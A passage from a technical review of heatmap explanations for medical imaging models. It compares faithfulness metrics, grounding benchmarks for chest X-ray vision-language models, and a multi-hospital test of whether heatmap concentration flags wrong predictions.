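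In Barekatain and Glocker's study, Grad-CAM also did best on DINO, and they conclude that DINO is the easiest of the four models to explain. But the models differed in size, with a "base" standard ViT, a small DINO, and tiny DeiT and Swin models. The scores also depend on the model's confidence, since a model that stays confident when most of the image is missing gets a large deletion area with almost any map. Low confidence can't explain why DINO also had the best insertion score, but the comparison can't separate the effect of its pretraining from that of its size.

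DINO is not always the best choice. On the oesophagus images, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.72 with DINO and 0.80 with supervised pretraining. Pretraining alone cannot explain why the studies disagree, because Grad-CAM also did worse than the relevance method on the DINO models in the first study.

On chest X-rays, better pretraining may improve the predictions without improving the maps. Cedro and Chlebus compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on photographs. For pneumothorax, pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87, but the share of Grad-CAM's hottest pixels inside the expert's outline stayed at 0.017, barely above chance. For COVID-19, that share rose slightly, from 0.229 to 0.266.

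### What replaces the missing pixels

The ranking can depend on what researchers put in place of the regions they remove, even when the maps and the model stay the same. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of photographs and found that a ResNet-50 responded to the pattern of black squares and began to predict classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Blacking out unimportant patches also changed its predictions quickly, so a deletion test could not distinguish the model's own LIME maps from random ones.

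A ViT allows a better solution because it processes a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. A CNN can't do this because it needs a complete grid of pixels. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches, the ViT usually kept its prediction until much of the image was gone, and its LIME maps outperformed random ones.

A small invented example shows how two maps can swap places. Suppose a pneumothorax model looks at only two regions of an X-ray, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One is the dark rim of air, with brightness 0.1. The other is a chest tube, with brightness 0.9. The model's score is

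z = 0.6 − 4 × (brightness of the rim) + 2 × (brightness of the tube)

For this X-ray, z = 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.0, which gives a probability of 0.88. The rim map ranks the rim first and the tube second, and the tube map does the reverse.

If researchers paint removed regions black, deleting the tube lowers z by 1.8, to 0.2. Deleting the rim raises z by 0.4 because it darkens a region that was already nearly black, so the tube map does better. If they instead blur each region until it matches the brightness of its surroundings, say 0.5, deleting the rim lowers z by 1.6 and deleting the tube lowers it by only 0.8, so the rim map does better.

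| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Tube map | Rim map |
|---|---|---|
| Regions painted black | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Regions blurred to 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Both results are valid because the two versions measure the effects of different changes, one turning a region black and the other blurring it into its surroundings. For pneumothorax, blurring comes closer to removing the disease, since air already looks black on an X-ray.

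In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that even for a linear model, the method with the best deletion score depends on what replaces the removed pixels. The gradient multiplied by the image gets the best possible score when the replacement is zero, but the plain gradient does when it is random noise between 0 and 1. They also compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, and the deletion ranking changed substantially with the replacement. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise reports that different removal tests often rank methods differently.

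Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider this reassuring. An insertion test starts from an image that contains only the replacement, and about 80% of the score came from images very unlike anything in the training data. A high score may mostly reflect how quickly a map makes the image look normal again. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image natural.

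### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured the effect of the replacement on a medical transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They tested four replacements on 116 scans: an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value, the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the removed patches. The table gives the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

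| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every map scored about the same as a random ranking. The "black" value was far darker than anything in the test scans, so the first few patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. All the areas are also close to one third, which is the average confidence of a three-class model whose output no longer depends on the image. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout both scored far better than a random ranking.

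Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of Rollout and Grad-CAM depended on the replacement. Rollout did better with black patches, Grad-CAM did better with white patches and with the scan's darkest value, and they tied with attention masking. But the differences were at most 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so these changes in rank may be due to chance. The more important result is that a poor replacement can hide the difference between a good map and a random one.

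They also describe their results as consistent with those of Barekatain and Glocker, because Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were again the strongest class-specific methods. The earlier study tested only those two, so it could not have shown that they were better than others.

More surprisingly, HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here. It is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies each patch by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients first, and averaging had seemed a likely reason for Grad-CAM's weakness on ViTs.

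All of these results come from one model with an accuracy of only 0.57. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should be faithful even to a weak model. They are right, but such a model often has low confidence before any patch is removed, which limits how much the maps can differ on this test.

### Maps for one class and maps for all

Attention rollout and last-layer attention are at a disadvantage in a deletion test that tracks the probability of one class, because they ignore the class. To measure this disadvantage, Poolpol and colleagues made versions of the gradient-based maps that also ignore the class, using absolute gradients and averaging the maps for the three classes. They then repeated the deletion test with attention masking.

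| Map | For one class | Class-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |

Grad-CAM beat both attention maps when it explained a single class but lost to both when it did not. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from information about the class. Averaging absolute gradients may exaggerate this effect because they mix evidence for a class with evidence against it. The team does not claim that its class-blind versions are the best possible.

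This disadvantage hardly affected the results of Chung and colleagues. Their models had only two classes, and they scored the maps on images with disease, so a map that highlighted whatever looked abnormal could score well without being specific to a class. The strong results for plain attention on bone X-rays may therefore not apply to chest X-ray models, which check for many findings at once.

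## Grounding benchmarks for vision-language models

A classifier gives one score per finding, and its heatmaps explain that score. A vision-language model takes an X-ray and text, such as a question, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability for each token. A heatmap can therefore explain the probability of a single "yes" or the combined probability of a whole paragraph of reasoning.

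A model can also answer from the question's text alone. If it answers yes whenever a question mentions fluid around the lung, the image does not affect that answer, and any area highlighted on a heatmap is misleading.

### Does the answer depend on the image?

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models use the X-ray by changing it while keeping the question fixed. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR images to a range of open models. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes every time. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received no X-rays, got 55.3% right, more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4 (46.6%), which both received them.

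Three vision-language models did use the image. They changed about half of their correct answers when the team swapped the X-ray for one from a patient with the opposite label. For 452 questions where a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, the team also blacked out either that box or an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest.

| Model | Correct answers changed by blacking out the finding | Correct answers changed by blacking out the other area |
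|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |

Most correct answers did not change when black patches covered the marked finding. Some X-rays had a second box that stayed visible, but even on those with a single box, no model changed more than 38% of its correct answers. The exact shares are uncertain because black patches are a crude way to remove a finding, as the deletion tests showed. Still, the radiologist's box is a fair target for a heatmap only when the answer depends on what is inside it, so a heatmap that highlighted the box would probably misrepresent many of these answers.

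### How MedGround-Bench selects its cases

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark, MedGround-Bench, around this condition. Its questions take the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" and are based on findings marked in three datasets: 2,108 questions come from VinDr-CXR, 2,657 from PadChest-GR, a Spanish dataset, and 1,405 from ImaGenome, which links sentences in MIMIC-CXR reports to anatomical regions. ImaGenome's boxes therefore surround a whole region, such as the left lung, while those in the other two datasets surround the finding itself.

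The questions only concern findings that are present, so the right answer is always yes. A case enters the benchmark if it passes three steps:

1. The model answers yes.
2. An image editor, RadEdit, repaints the marked region so that the finding disappears, and the model now answers no.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the marked region instead, in two versions, and the model still answers yes both times.

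The second step removes yes answers that a model gives by default. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% passed all three steps. The team ran the filter on six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families. About 5% of the model-question pairs passed (1,880 of 37,020), ranging from 1.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VinDr-CXR to 19.9% for MedGemma-4B on ImaGenome. The two MedGemma models account for 55% of the pairs that passed, so the benchmark's averages reflect them more than the other four.

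The filter depends on how well RadEdit edits the image. If the editor leaves traces of the finding, the model may correctly still answer yes, and the filter drops a valid case. If the editor damages something else in the region, the answer may change because of that damage rather than the removal of the finding. A larger edit is also more likely to change the answer, which may be why 9.5% of cases passed the filter on ImaGenome, which has large boxes, but only 3.4% on VinDr-CXR. Within ImaGenome, questions with more than two marked regions made up 28% of the original set and 45% of the cases that passed.

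Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may exclude findings that depend on a global cue, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. They also note that a region that passes the filter is necessary for the answer but may not be the only evidence. A faithful heatmap would score lower if it also highlighted a second region the model had used.

### What the existing heatmaps scored

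The team tested 11 existing methods. For the heatmaps, software kept the hottest 10% of the non-zero pixels, drew a tight box around each connected patch and compared the boxes with the expert's. The table gives IoU in percent for nine of these methods and for MedFocus, the team's own method. The last column gives recall, the share of the expert's region that the boxes covered.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR | Recall on ImaGenome |
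|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Attention from one head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 19.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| RISE (random masks) | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 24.2 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 36.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 80.6 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 99.9 |
| Model writes box coordinates | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 17.7 |
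| Model names a region, MedSAM outlines it | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 | 74.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 80.1 |

Gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies one layer's attention by its gradients, appears to be the best existing method on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, but its scores follow the pattern that a box around almost the whole image would produce. Its recall is almost 100% on all three datasets, and its precision equals its IoU (39.2% on ImaGenome). If the expert's region covers 390 of an image's 1,000 pixels and the box covers all 1,000, precision and IoU are both 390/1,000, or 39%.

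The hottest 10% of pixels cannot fill an image, but if they form a thin, connected line along its edges, the tight box around them covers the whole image. The tuning procedure may have encouraged such maps, because Xiong and colleagues chose the layer for this method by its average IoU on 144 held-out PadChest-GR questions, and on that dataset a box around nearly the whole image beats every other existing method.

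Gradient-weighted attention is more useful as a baseline than as an explanation. No existing method beats it on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR, but occlusion clearly beats it on VinDr-CXR, where the boxes are small. Attention rollout seems to be worse than chance. On ImaGenome, 12.7% of its highlighted area lay inside the expert's region, compared with about 39% expected for randomly placed boxes.

The fixed 10% threshold might have disadvantaged some methods, so the team also tuned it for each method and model. Tuning raised the average score over all cases from 14.0 to 25.3 for attention from one head, from 13.2 to 26.4 for Integrated Gradients, and from 20.4 to 25.8 for occlusion. This only brought them level with gradient-weighted attention, which averages 26.3 when weighted by the number of cases and draws a box around nearly the whole image.

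Grad-CAM's results also depend heavily on the model. On Lingshu-7B, a medical model tested separately, Grad-CAM's IoU on ImaGenome was only 8.9, and its recall was 11% instead of 81%.

In a second version of the benchmark, with 2,060 cases, the models reasoned step by step before answering. Many methods did worse. Grad-CAM++, for example, fell from 30.5 to 23.7 on ImaGenome, probably because the heatmap had to explain the probability of the whole text, including many words that have little to do with the finding. The two versions also contain different cases, so reasoning may not account for the entire drop.

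### MedFocus: masking named parts of the chest

MedFocus doesn't score pixels. It tests which of 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the heart, the model's answer depends on:

1. Software takes a healthy X-ray with all 11 regions marked and transfers the marks to the patient's X-ray. It uses unbalanced optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to rearrange the brightness of one image into the other while allowing for brightness that disease adds or removes. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, then refines the marks.
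2. The software blacks out a box around one region and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. It repeats this for every region and for four pairs, such as both lungs.
3. The region or pair with the largest effect becomes the explanation. If no mask lowers the probability of the answer below 75% of its original value, MedFocus returns the whole image.

For an answer of several tokens, the effect of masking a region is

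Δ = sum over tokens of max(0, log p(token, original image) − log p(token, masked image))

and exp(−Δ) is the fraction of the probability that remains, counting only tokens that became less likely. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.90. If masking the heart lowers this to 0.81, the fraction is 0.90. If masking the left lung lowers it to 0.45 and masking both lungs lowers it to 0.18, the fractions are 0.50 and 0.20, so MedFocus returns both lungs.

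MedFocus had the highest IoU on all three datasets and averaged 37.9 over all cases. It also gives its explanation a name, which a clinician may find easier to use than a coloured patch. Part of its lead probably comes from a good match with the benchmark, because its 11 regions come from ImaGenome, whose boxes mark the same kind of region. On VinDr-CXR, it scored 14.9, only slightly more than occlusion's 13.6, and 16% of its highlighted area lay inside the expert's boxes, compared with 22% for occlusion.

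The fixed list of regions also limits MedFocus's precision. For a small nodule, the most precise region it can choose is usually a whole lung. On ImaGenome, MedFocus's explanations included the left lung in 75% of cases and the right lung in 74%. Xiong and colleagues didn't compare it with a fixed box around both lungs. Such simple references can be hard to beat, as the average mark was for Grad-CAM in the study by Arun and colleagues.

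In a test that didn't use the expert's boxes, the team masked the region MedFocus had chosen and, separately, a box of the same size elsewhere. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the chosen region masked and 0.57 with the other box masked. This is weak support because MedFocus chooses the region that has the largest effect.

MedFocus still did well on ImaGenome for reasoning answers, scoring 53.0. But when its scores are averaged across the six models, weighted by their numbers of cases, they are lower for reasoning answers than for direct answers on both VinDr-CXR (about 10 versus 14.9) and PadChest-GR (about 27 versus 33.0).

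### Models trained to locate a phrase

The models in MedGround-Bench did badly when asked to give the coordinates of their evidence, but models trained to do this do much better. In phrase grounding, a model receives an X-ray and a phrase from a report, such as "left lower lung consolidation", and draws a box around what the phrase describes. The standard test is MS-CXR, a set of about 1,160 phrases covering eight findings, with boxes on MIMIC-CXR images.

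Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025), in *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, compared several such models with their own, MedGrounder, on 176 test phrases. The table gives the percentage of phrases for which the predicted and expert areas had an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Model | Human-marked phrases in training | Phrases with one box | Phrases with several boxes | All phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
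| MedRPG | 624 | 73.9 | 2.6 | 58.5 |
| AGPT | 624 | 73.9 | 5.3 | 59.1 |
| MAIRA-2 | 73,043 | 55.1 | 36.8 | 51.1 |
| MedGrounder | 815 | 65.7 | 41.1 | 60.3 |

MedRPG and AGPT always draw one box, which helps them when one is correct but makes them fail on findings in both lungs. MedGrounder's overall lead over AGPT is about two phrases. MedGrounder needed few human-drawn boxes because it first trained on 137,065 images from ImaGenome, whose anatomical boxes come from software. Without that first stage, its mean IoU on MS-CXR was 22.0 instead of 55.8.

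Even a trained model locates some diseases much less accurately than others. MedGrounder's mean IoU was 78.3 for an enlarged heart, 45.3 for pneumothorax and 34.4 for lung opacity. Most of its boxes were at least in the right place. Its F1 score was 88.3 when a box counted as correct if its centre lay inside the expert's region.

### Cross-attention maps from diffusion models

Other methods locate phrases without training on boxes. BioViL learns to match X-rays with their reports, then forms a heatmap from the similarity between a phrase and each part of the image. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of this general type on chest X-rays. The models located large, well-defined findings reasonably well but did much worse on small or diffuse ones.

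Heatmaps can also come from diffusion models, which learn to create X-rays from report sentences by removing noise from an image in many small steps. At each step, cross-attention layers bring in the text. These layers work like self-attention, except that the queries come from image locations and the keys from words. Each location therefore has an attention weight for every word, and the weights for one word across all locations form a heatmap.

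Vilouras, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Medical Phrase Grounding with Off-the-shelf Diffusion Models*, ran real X-rays and their matching sentences through an existing diffusion model and averaged the model's attention maps over the words, the middle layers and the middle timesteps. The mean IoU on MS-CXR was 22.8, against 21.5 for BioViL and 21.9 for its successor BioViL-T. The scores vary so much between findings that this is effectively a tie. On pneumothorax, the diffusion model's IoU was 5.3, and its heatmap separated pixels inside the annotated box from those outside no better than chance.

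The phrases in these benchmarks can include the location of the finding. When Vilouras and colleagues used only the maps for words that name the disease, the mean IoU on a subset of phrases fell from 20.9 to 13.6. They attribute the drop to the loss of location words such as "right" and "bibasilar" (at the base of both lungs). A classifier isn't given these words, so phrase-grounding scores are not comparable with the classifier results in earlier sections.

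In *Generate to Ground*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025) replaced the diffusion model's general text encoder with one trained on chest X-ray reports and reported a mean IoU of 0.54, about twice BioViL's. The two figures are probably not comparable, because Nützel and colleagues seem to average the IoU of the marked area with the IoU of the background, while the BioViL figures they copied from its original paper use ordinary IoU. Including the background can greatly raise a score, as it did for the pixel agreement that Zhu and colleagues used. If the box covers 5% of the image, even a map that marks nothing scores 0.475.

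A fairer comparison is the contrast-to-noise ratio, which needs no threshold. It divides the difference between the average heat inside and outside the box by the overall spread of the values. The new model scored slightly higher than the better version of BioViL (1.21 against 1.14), but lower for pneumothorax (0.45 against 0.74).

In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models*, Vilouras, Stogiannidis and colleagues (2025) report that a standard chest X-ray diffusion model's attention for a phrase often spreads over unrelated parts of the image. They retrained only the model's representations of anatomical words so that its attention concentrated where the named region usually lies, and report better results on MS-CXR than earlier methods. This makes the maps more useful for finding disease, but a map trained to highlight the expected region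 will look right whether or not the model needed that region for anything else.

Trained box-drawing models are clearly ahead of these heatmaps. MedGrounder reached a mean IoU of 55.8, more than twice the 22.8 in the first diffusion study, although the test phrases differed. That study found the opposite. It measured a mean IoU of only 9.4 for MedRPG and concluded that models trained on scarce boxes do worse. But it used MedRPG's published weights. After Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson retrained MedRPG, 58.5% of its predictions had an IoU of at least 50, so its mean IoU must have been at least 29.

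### Reports with boxes

A model can also write a whole report and link its sentences to boxes on the image. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for this task, with 4,555 X-rays in the version that Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson used. Each sentence has no box, one box or several. About 41% of the test sentences have none, for example because they describe normal anatomy, so the dataset also tests whether a model leaves out boxes when there is nothing to mark.

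Some models output the boxes as text. In an example from *CURE* (2026), a sentence about a slight atelectasis ends with the numbers 0.29, 0.66, 0.18 and 0.20. The first two give the centre of the box and the last two its width and height, all as fractions of the image, so this box covers 3.6% of the X-ray.

*MAIRA-2* (2024) introduced a model that writes such reports and a scoring method, RadFact, in which a language model compares each sentence with the radiologist's report. The logical score measures whether the sentences are correct, the grounding score measures whether the correct sentences also have correct boxes, and the spatial score counts a sentence with boxes as correct only if both its text and location are right. Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson compared MAIRA-2's complete reports with reports in which MAIRA-2 wrote the text and MedGrounder drew the boxes.

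| PadChest-GR, F1 in percent | Logical | Grounding | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 alone | 53.9 | 77.6 | 27.9 |
| MAIRA-2's text with MedGrounder's boxes | 53.7 | 75.4 | 28.2 |

When a sentence is right, its box usually is too, but the sentences are often wrong, so better text would probably improve the combined result more than better boxes.

When the models received the radiologists' own sentences instead, MedGrounder drew exactly the right set of boxes for 62.2% of them and MAIRA-2 for 60.7%. These figures also overstate how well the models place boxes, because a model that never drew one would score about 41%. MedGrounder was right on 47.6% of sentences with one box and 24.5% of those with several, while MAIRA-2 was right on 45.8% and 14.9%.

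A newer test on PadChest-GR, in *APED-CXR* (2026), gives no credit when a model draws no box, so a model that never draws one scores 0. The test uses 402 real boxes and 1,691 pairs of an image and an absent finding, and it counts any box drawn for an absent finding as an error. A model that found 200 of the real boxes and drew 200 false ones would have an F1 score of 2 × 200 / (2 × 200 + 200 + 202), or about 0.50.

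Results from different papers remain hard to compare. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, tests models on both MS-CXR and PadChest-GR but uses mean average precision, a measure from object detection, instead of mean IoU or the share of exact matches.

### What a predicted box can explain

An accurate box helps a radiologist check a sentence quickly, but it doesn't show why the model wrote the sentence. When MedGrounder adds boxes to another model's report, it has no access to that model's reasoning. MedGrounder would draw the same box around a pneumothorax whether the other model had detected the rim of air or a chest tube.

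MAIRA-2 writes both the text and the boxes, but the boxes may not show what led it to write the text. It is trained to match human-annotated boxes, so it could learn to mention a pneumothorax because of a tube and still draw the box around the rim. To check, researchers could remove the contents of each predicted box and see whether the model still writes the sentence. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a similar test with radiologists' boxes, but Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson did not test predicted boxes this way.

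MedGround-Bench provides some evidence on models without such training. In each of its cases, editing the marked region had changed the model's answer. Yet when Xiong and colleagues asked the models for the coordinates of their evidence, the average IoU with that region was between 2.5 and 8.2. The models did better when they named the region in words and MedSAM outlined it, but the resulting boxes were so broad that they scored about as well as a box around nearly the whole image.

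## Three hospitals: can a heatmap reveal a wrong prediction

Developers often present heatmaps as a safeguard, assuming that a reader will notice when a model relied on the wrong part of an X-ray. Chapagai and colleagues tested an automatic version of this check at hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. They asked whether a measurable property of the heatmap separates right predictions from wrong ones, and whether it adds information beyond the model's confidence.

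### Two models at three sites

The team trained a DenseNet-121 and a standard ViT (ViT-B/16) on NIH X-rays. They then tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. The Hanoi images come from two hospitals, so the three sites cover four hospitals. Radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi test images, so those labels are cleaner than the NIH's software-generated labels.

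Each pair of an X-ray and a finding counts as one decision. Each model made 303,768 decisions, covering 12 findings at the NIH and in Hanoi and eight at Stanford. A model "flags" a finding when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold that the team tuned on NIH data.

Of the DenseNet-121's flags, 64% were false at the NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi. The ViT's shares were slightly higher. A reliable warning that a particular flag is wrong would therefore be valuable.

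The thresholds also transferred badly, even though the models still ranked X-rays well, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. For edema at Stanford, the DenseNet-121 had an AUROC of 0.83, but the share of cases it flagged fell from 42% at the NIH to less than 1%.

### Where the maps pointed

The Stanford images include 520 findings from the CheXlocalize benchmark, which also provides hit rates for radiologists. The table gives hit rates for these 520 findings and for all findings with expert marks.

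| Findings | DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | ViT, Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, benchmark (520) | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Stanford, all marked (827) | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
| NIH, all marked (191) | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
| Hanoi, all marked (1,243) | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |

Results differed widely between findings, which the averages don't show. The DenseNet-121's hottest point lay inside the box for 96% of enlarged hearts in the NIH set, but for only 5% of cases of thickened pleura (the lining around the lung) in Hanoi. The ViT's hottest point never fell on a pneumothorax in the NIH set.

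At Stanford, the DenseNet-121's hit rate was higher for the findings it flagged (0.687) than for all marked findings (0.541), as expected if its correct flags depended on the disease. The ViT's hit rate was lower for flagged findings (0.151) than for all marked findings (0.368), which is hard to reconcile with a faithful map. The mix of findings may explain part of the drop. The ViT flagged an enlarged heart on only 28 X-rays, although 220 showed one, and the heart is large and easy for a map to hit.

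### Anatomical enrichment

A hospital has no expert marks for new patients, so it can't compute a hit rate on them. Chapagai and colleagues instead reduced each map to a number that needs no marks, the anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

Software outlines the lungs and heart, and the chest region is the area around them plus a small margin. Enrichment is the share of the heat inside this region divided by the share of the image the region covers. If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the enrichment is 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6. Evenly spread heat gives 1, and heat entirely inside the region gives 2, the maximum for this image. Dividing by the region's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. If the region covered 70% of the image, the same 80% of the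 heat would give only 1.14.

Enrichment is a coarse measure because heat on the wrong lung, or on the part of a chest tube inside the region, counts as much as heat on the disease. It can expose a model that relies on a marker in the corner of the film, but it is poorly suited to detecting reliance on chest tubes, the best-documented shortcut for pneumothorax.

For the DenseNet-121's flags, the median enrichment of Grad-CAM was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site. The ViT's Grad-CAM maps were close to uniform, with median enrichment between 0.98 and 1.21. Between 21% and 51% of these maps scored below 1, depending on the site and on whether the flags were right.

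The team compared Grad-CAM with LIME and SHAP on a subset of X-rays. LIME, as in the Warsaw study, relies on altered copies of the image. SHAP takes the difference between the prediction for this image and the predictions for a set of background images, and divides it among the pixels. On the ViT, Grad-CAM's enrichment had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.22 with that of LIME and SHAP, while the correlation between LIME and SHAP was 0.51 to 0.62. The team therefore relied mainly on LIME and SHAP for the ViT.

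Disagreement with LIME isn't enough to reject a map, because LIME also agreed poorly with Grad-CAM at some sites on the DenseNet-121, where Grad-CAM is exactly the positive part of the evidence in the final grid. SHAP provides stronger evidence against the ViT's maps, because it agreed well with Grad-CAM on the DenseNet-121 (0.66 to 0.79) but not on the ViT.

Those maps nevertheless passed a randomization test, which shows that a map can depend on what a model learned and still explain it poorly. After the team randomized the ViT's output layer, the new maps had an average rank correlation of −0.125 with the originals.

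### The maps changed with the hospital

The team specified three hypotheses before the analysis. The first was that maps of the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. For the DenseNet-121, this held for many findings. Enrichment fell significantly for five of six at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose significantly for none. For an enlarged heart, median enrichment fell from 1.94 at the NIH to 1.71 at Stanford. For the ViT, enrichment rose for some findings and fell for others.

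The DenseNet-121's overall median enrichment was 1.60 at the NIH and 1.59 at Stanford, so a hospital that tracked only this number would have seen nothing unusual. Yet enrichment fell for most of the findings that remained at Stanford. The overall median probably hid this fall because Stanford has no label for "infiltration", a loose term for hazy shadows in the lung. Infiltration accounted for more than a fifth of the model's NIH flags and had a low median of 1.44, so leaving it out raised the overall median.

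A change in the maps also doesn't mean that the predictions have become less reliable. In Hanoi, the DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated for several findings, but its average AUROC over ten findings was higher than at the NIH (0.893 against 0.829). The higher AUROC is probably partly due to cleaner labels in Hanoi.

### Right flags, wrong flags and confidence

The second hypothesis was that correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The team tested this with an AUROC for error detection, which compares correct flags with wrong ones instead of X-rays with and without a finding.

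They compared enrichment with the model's confidence, measured as the log-odds distance between its predicted probability and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.20, the distance is about 0.3 for a probability of 0.25 and about 2.2 for a probability of 0.70.

The third hypothesis was that enrichment would improve an error detector based on confidence. The team fitted a logistic model to half of the NIH test patients:

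probability that the flag is right = σ(a + b × confidence + c × mirror agreement + d × enrichment)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and mirror agreement measures how little flipping the X-ray left to right changes the prediction. They fitted a second model without enrichment and compared it with the first on the other NIH patients and at the new sites. The table's last column gives the change in AUROC from including enrichment.

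| Model and site | Confidence alone | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was close to useless for identifying wrong predictions, except with the DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. Even there, most of the signal disappeared when each finding was analysed separately. Across all sites, the team could examine 20 combinations of finding and site for the DenseNet-121. Enrichment beat chance in three of them and confidence in 14. For the ViT, enrichment beat chance in none of the 23 combinations the team could examine, while confidence did so in 18.

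Adding enrichment to the detector never improved it meaningfully. The largest measured gains were 0.005 for flags and 0.008 for findings the model had not flagged. For a detector fitted at the NIH, the 95% confidence intervals excluded any gain above 0.011.

Chapagai and colleagues suggest that this failure occurs because a confident false flag comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. Overlap between enrichment and confidence does not explain the failure, because the two were almost uncorrelated for flags.

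*Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in another part of the Hanoi data. It used Integrated Gradients to study three models, including cases where they named the wrong finding on an abnormal X-ray. The maps for these errors put 9.8% more heat on real abnormalities than expected by chance. A model may highlight a real shadow but give it the wrong name, and a radiologist who checks only the location would then miss the error. The analysis left out pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, which are among the most important findings.

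Confidence was also a modest signal of error, but it is hard to improve on. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that none of the advanced scores consistently outperformed the model's ordinary output probability.

### Why the relation reversed in Hanoi

At the NIH, when two of the DenseNet-121's flags had the same confidence and mirror agreement, the one with the more concentrated map was slightly more likely to be wrong. The detector therefore gave enrichment a small negative weight, so that an increase of one standard deviation lowered the odds that a flag was right by about 7%. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right, so the detector lowered their scores when it should have raised them. The relationship between concentration and correctness shifted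 in the same direction for LIME and SHAP, so Grad-CAM alone can't be responsible.

Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to case mix, meaning which findings the model flagged and how often its flags for each finding were wrong. Suppose, for example, that every infiltration map has an enrichment of 1.4 and every enlarged-heart map has an enrichment of 1.9. Within either finding, enrichment then cannot separate right flags from wrong ones.

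| Hospital | Infiltration flags that are right | Enlarged-heart flags that are right | AUROC of enrichment, both findings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.40 |
| B | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.75 |

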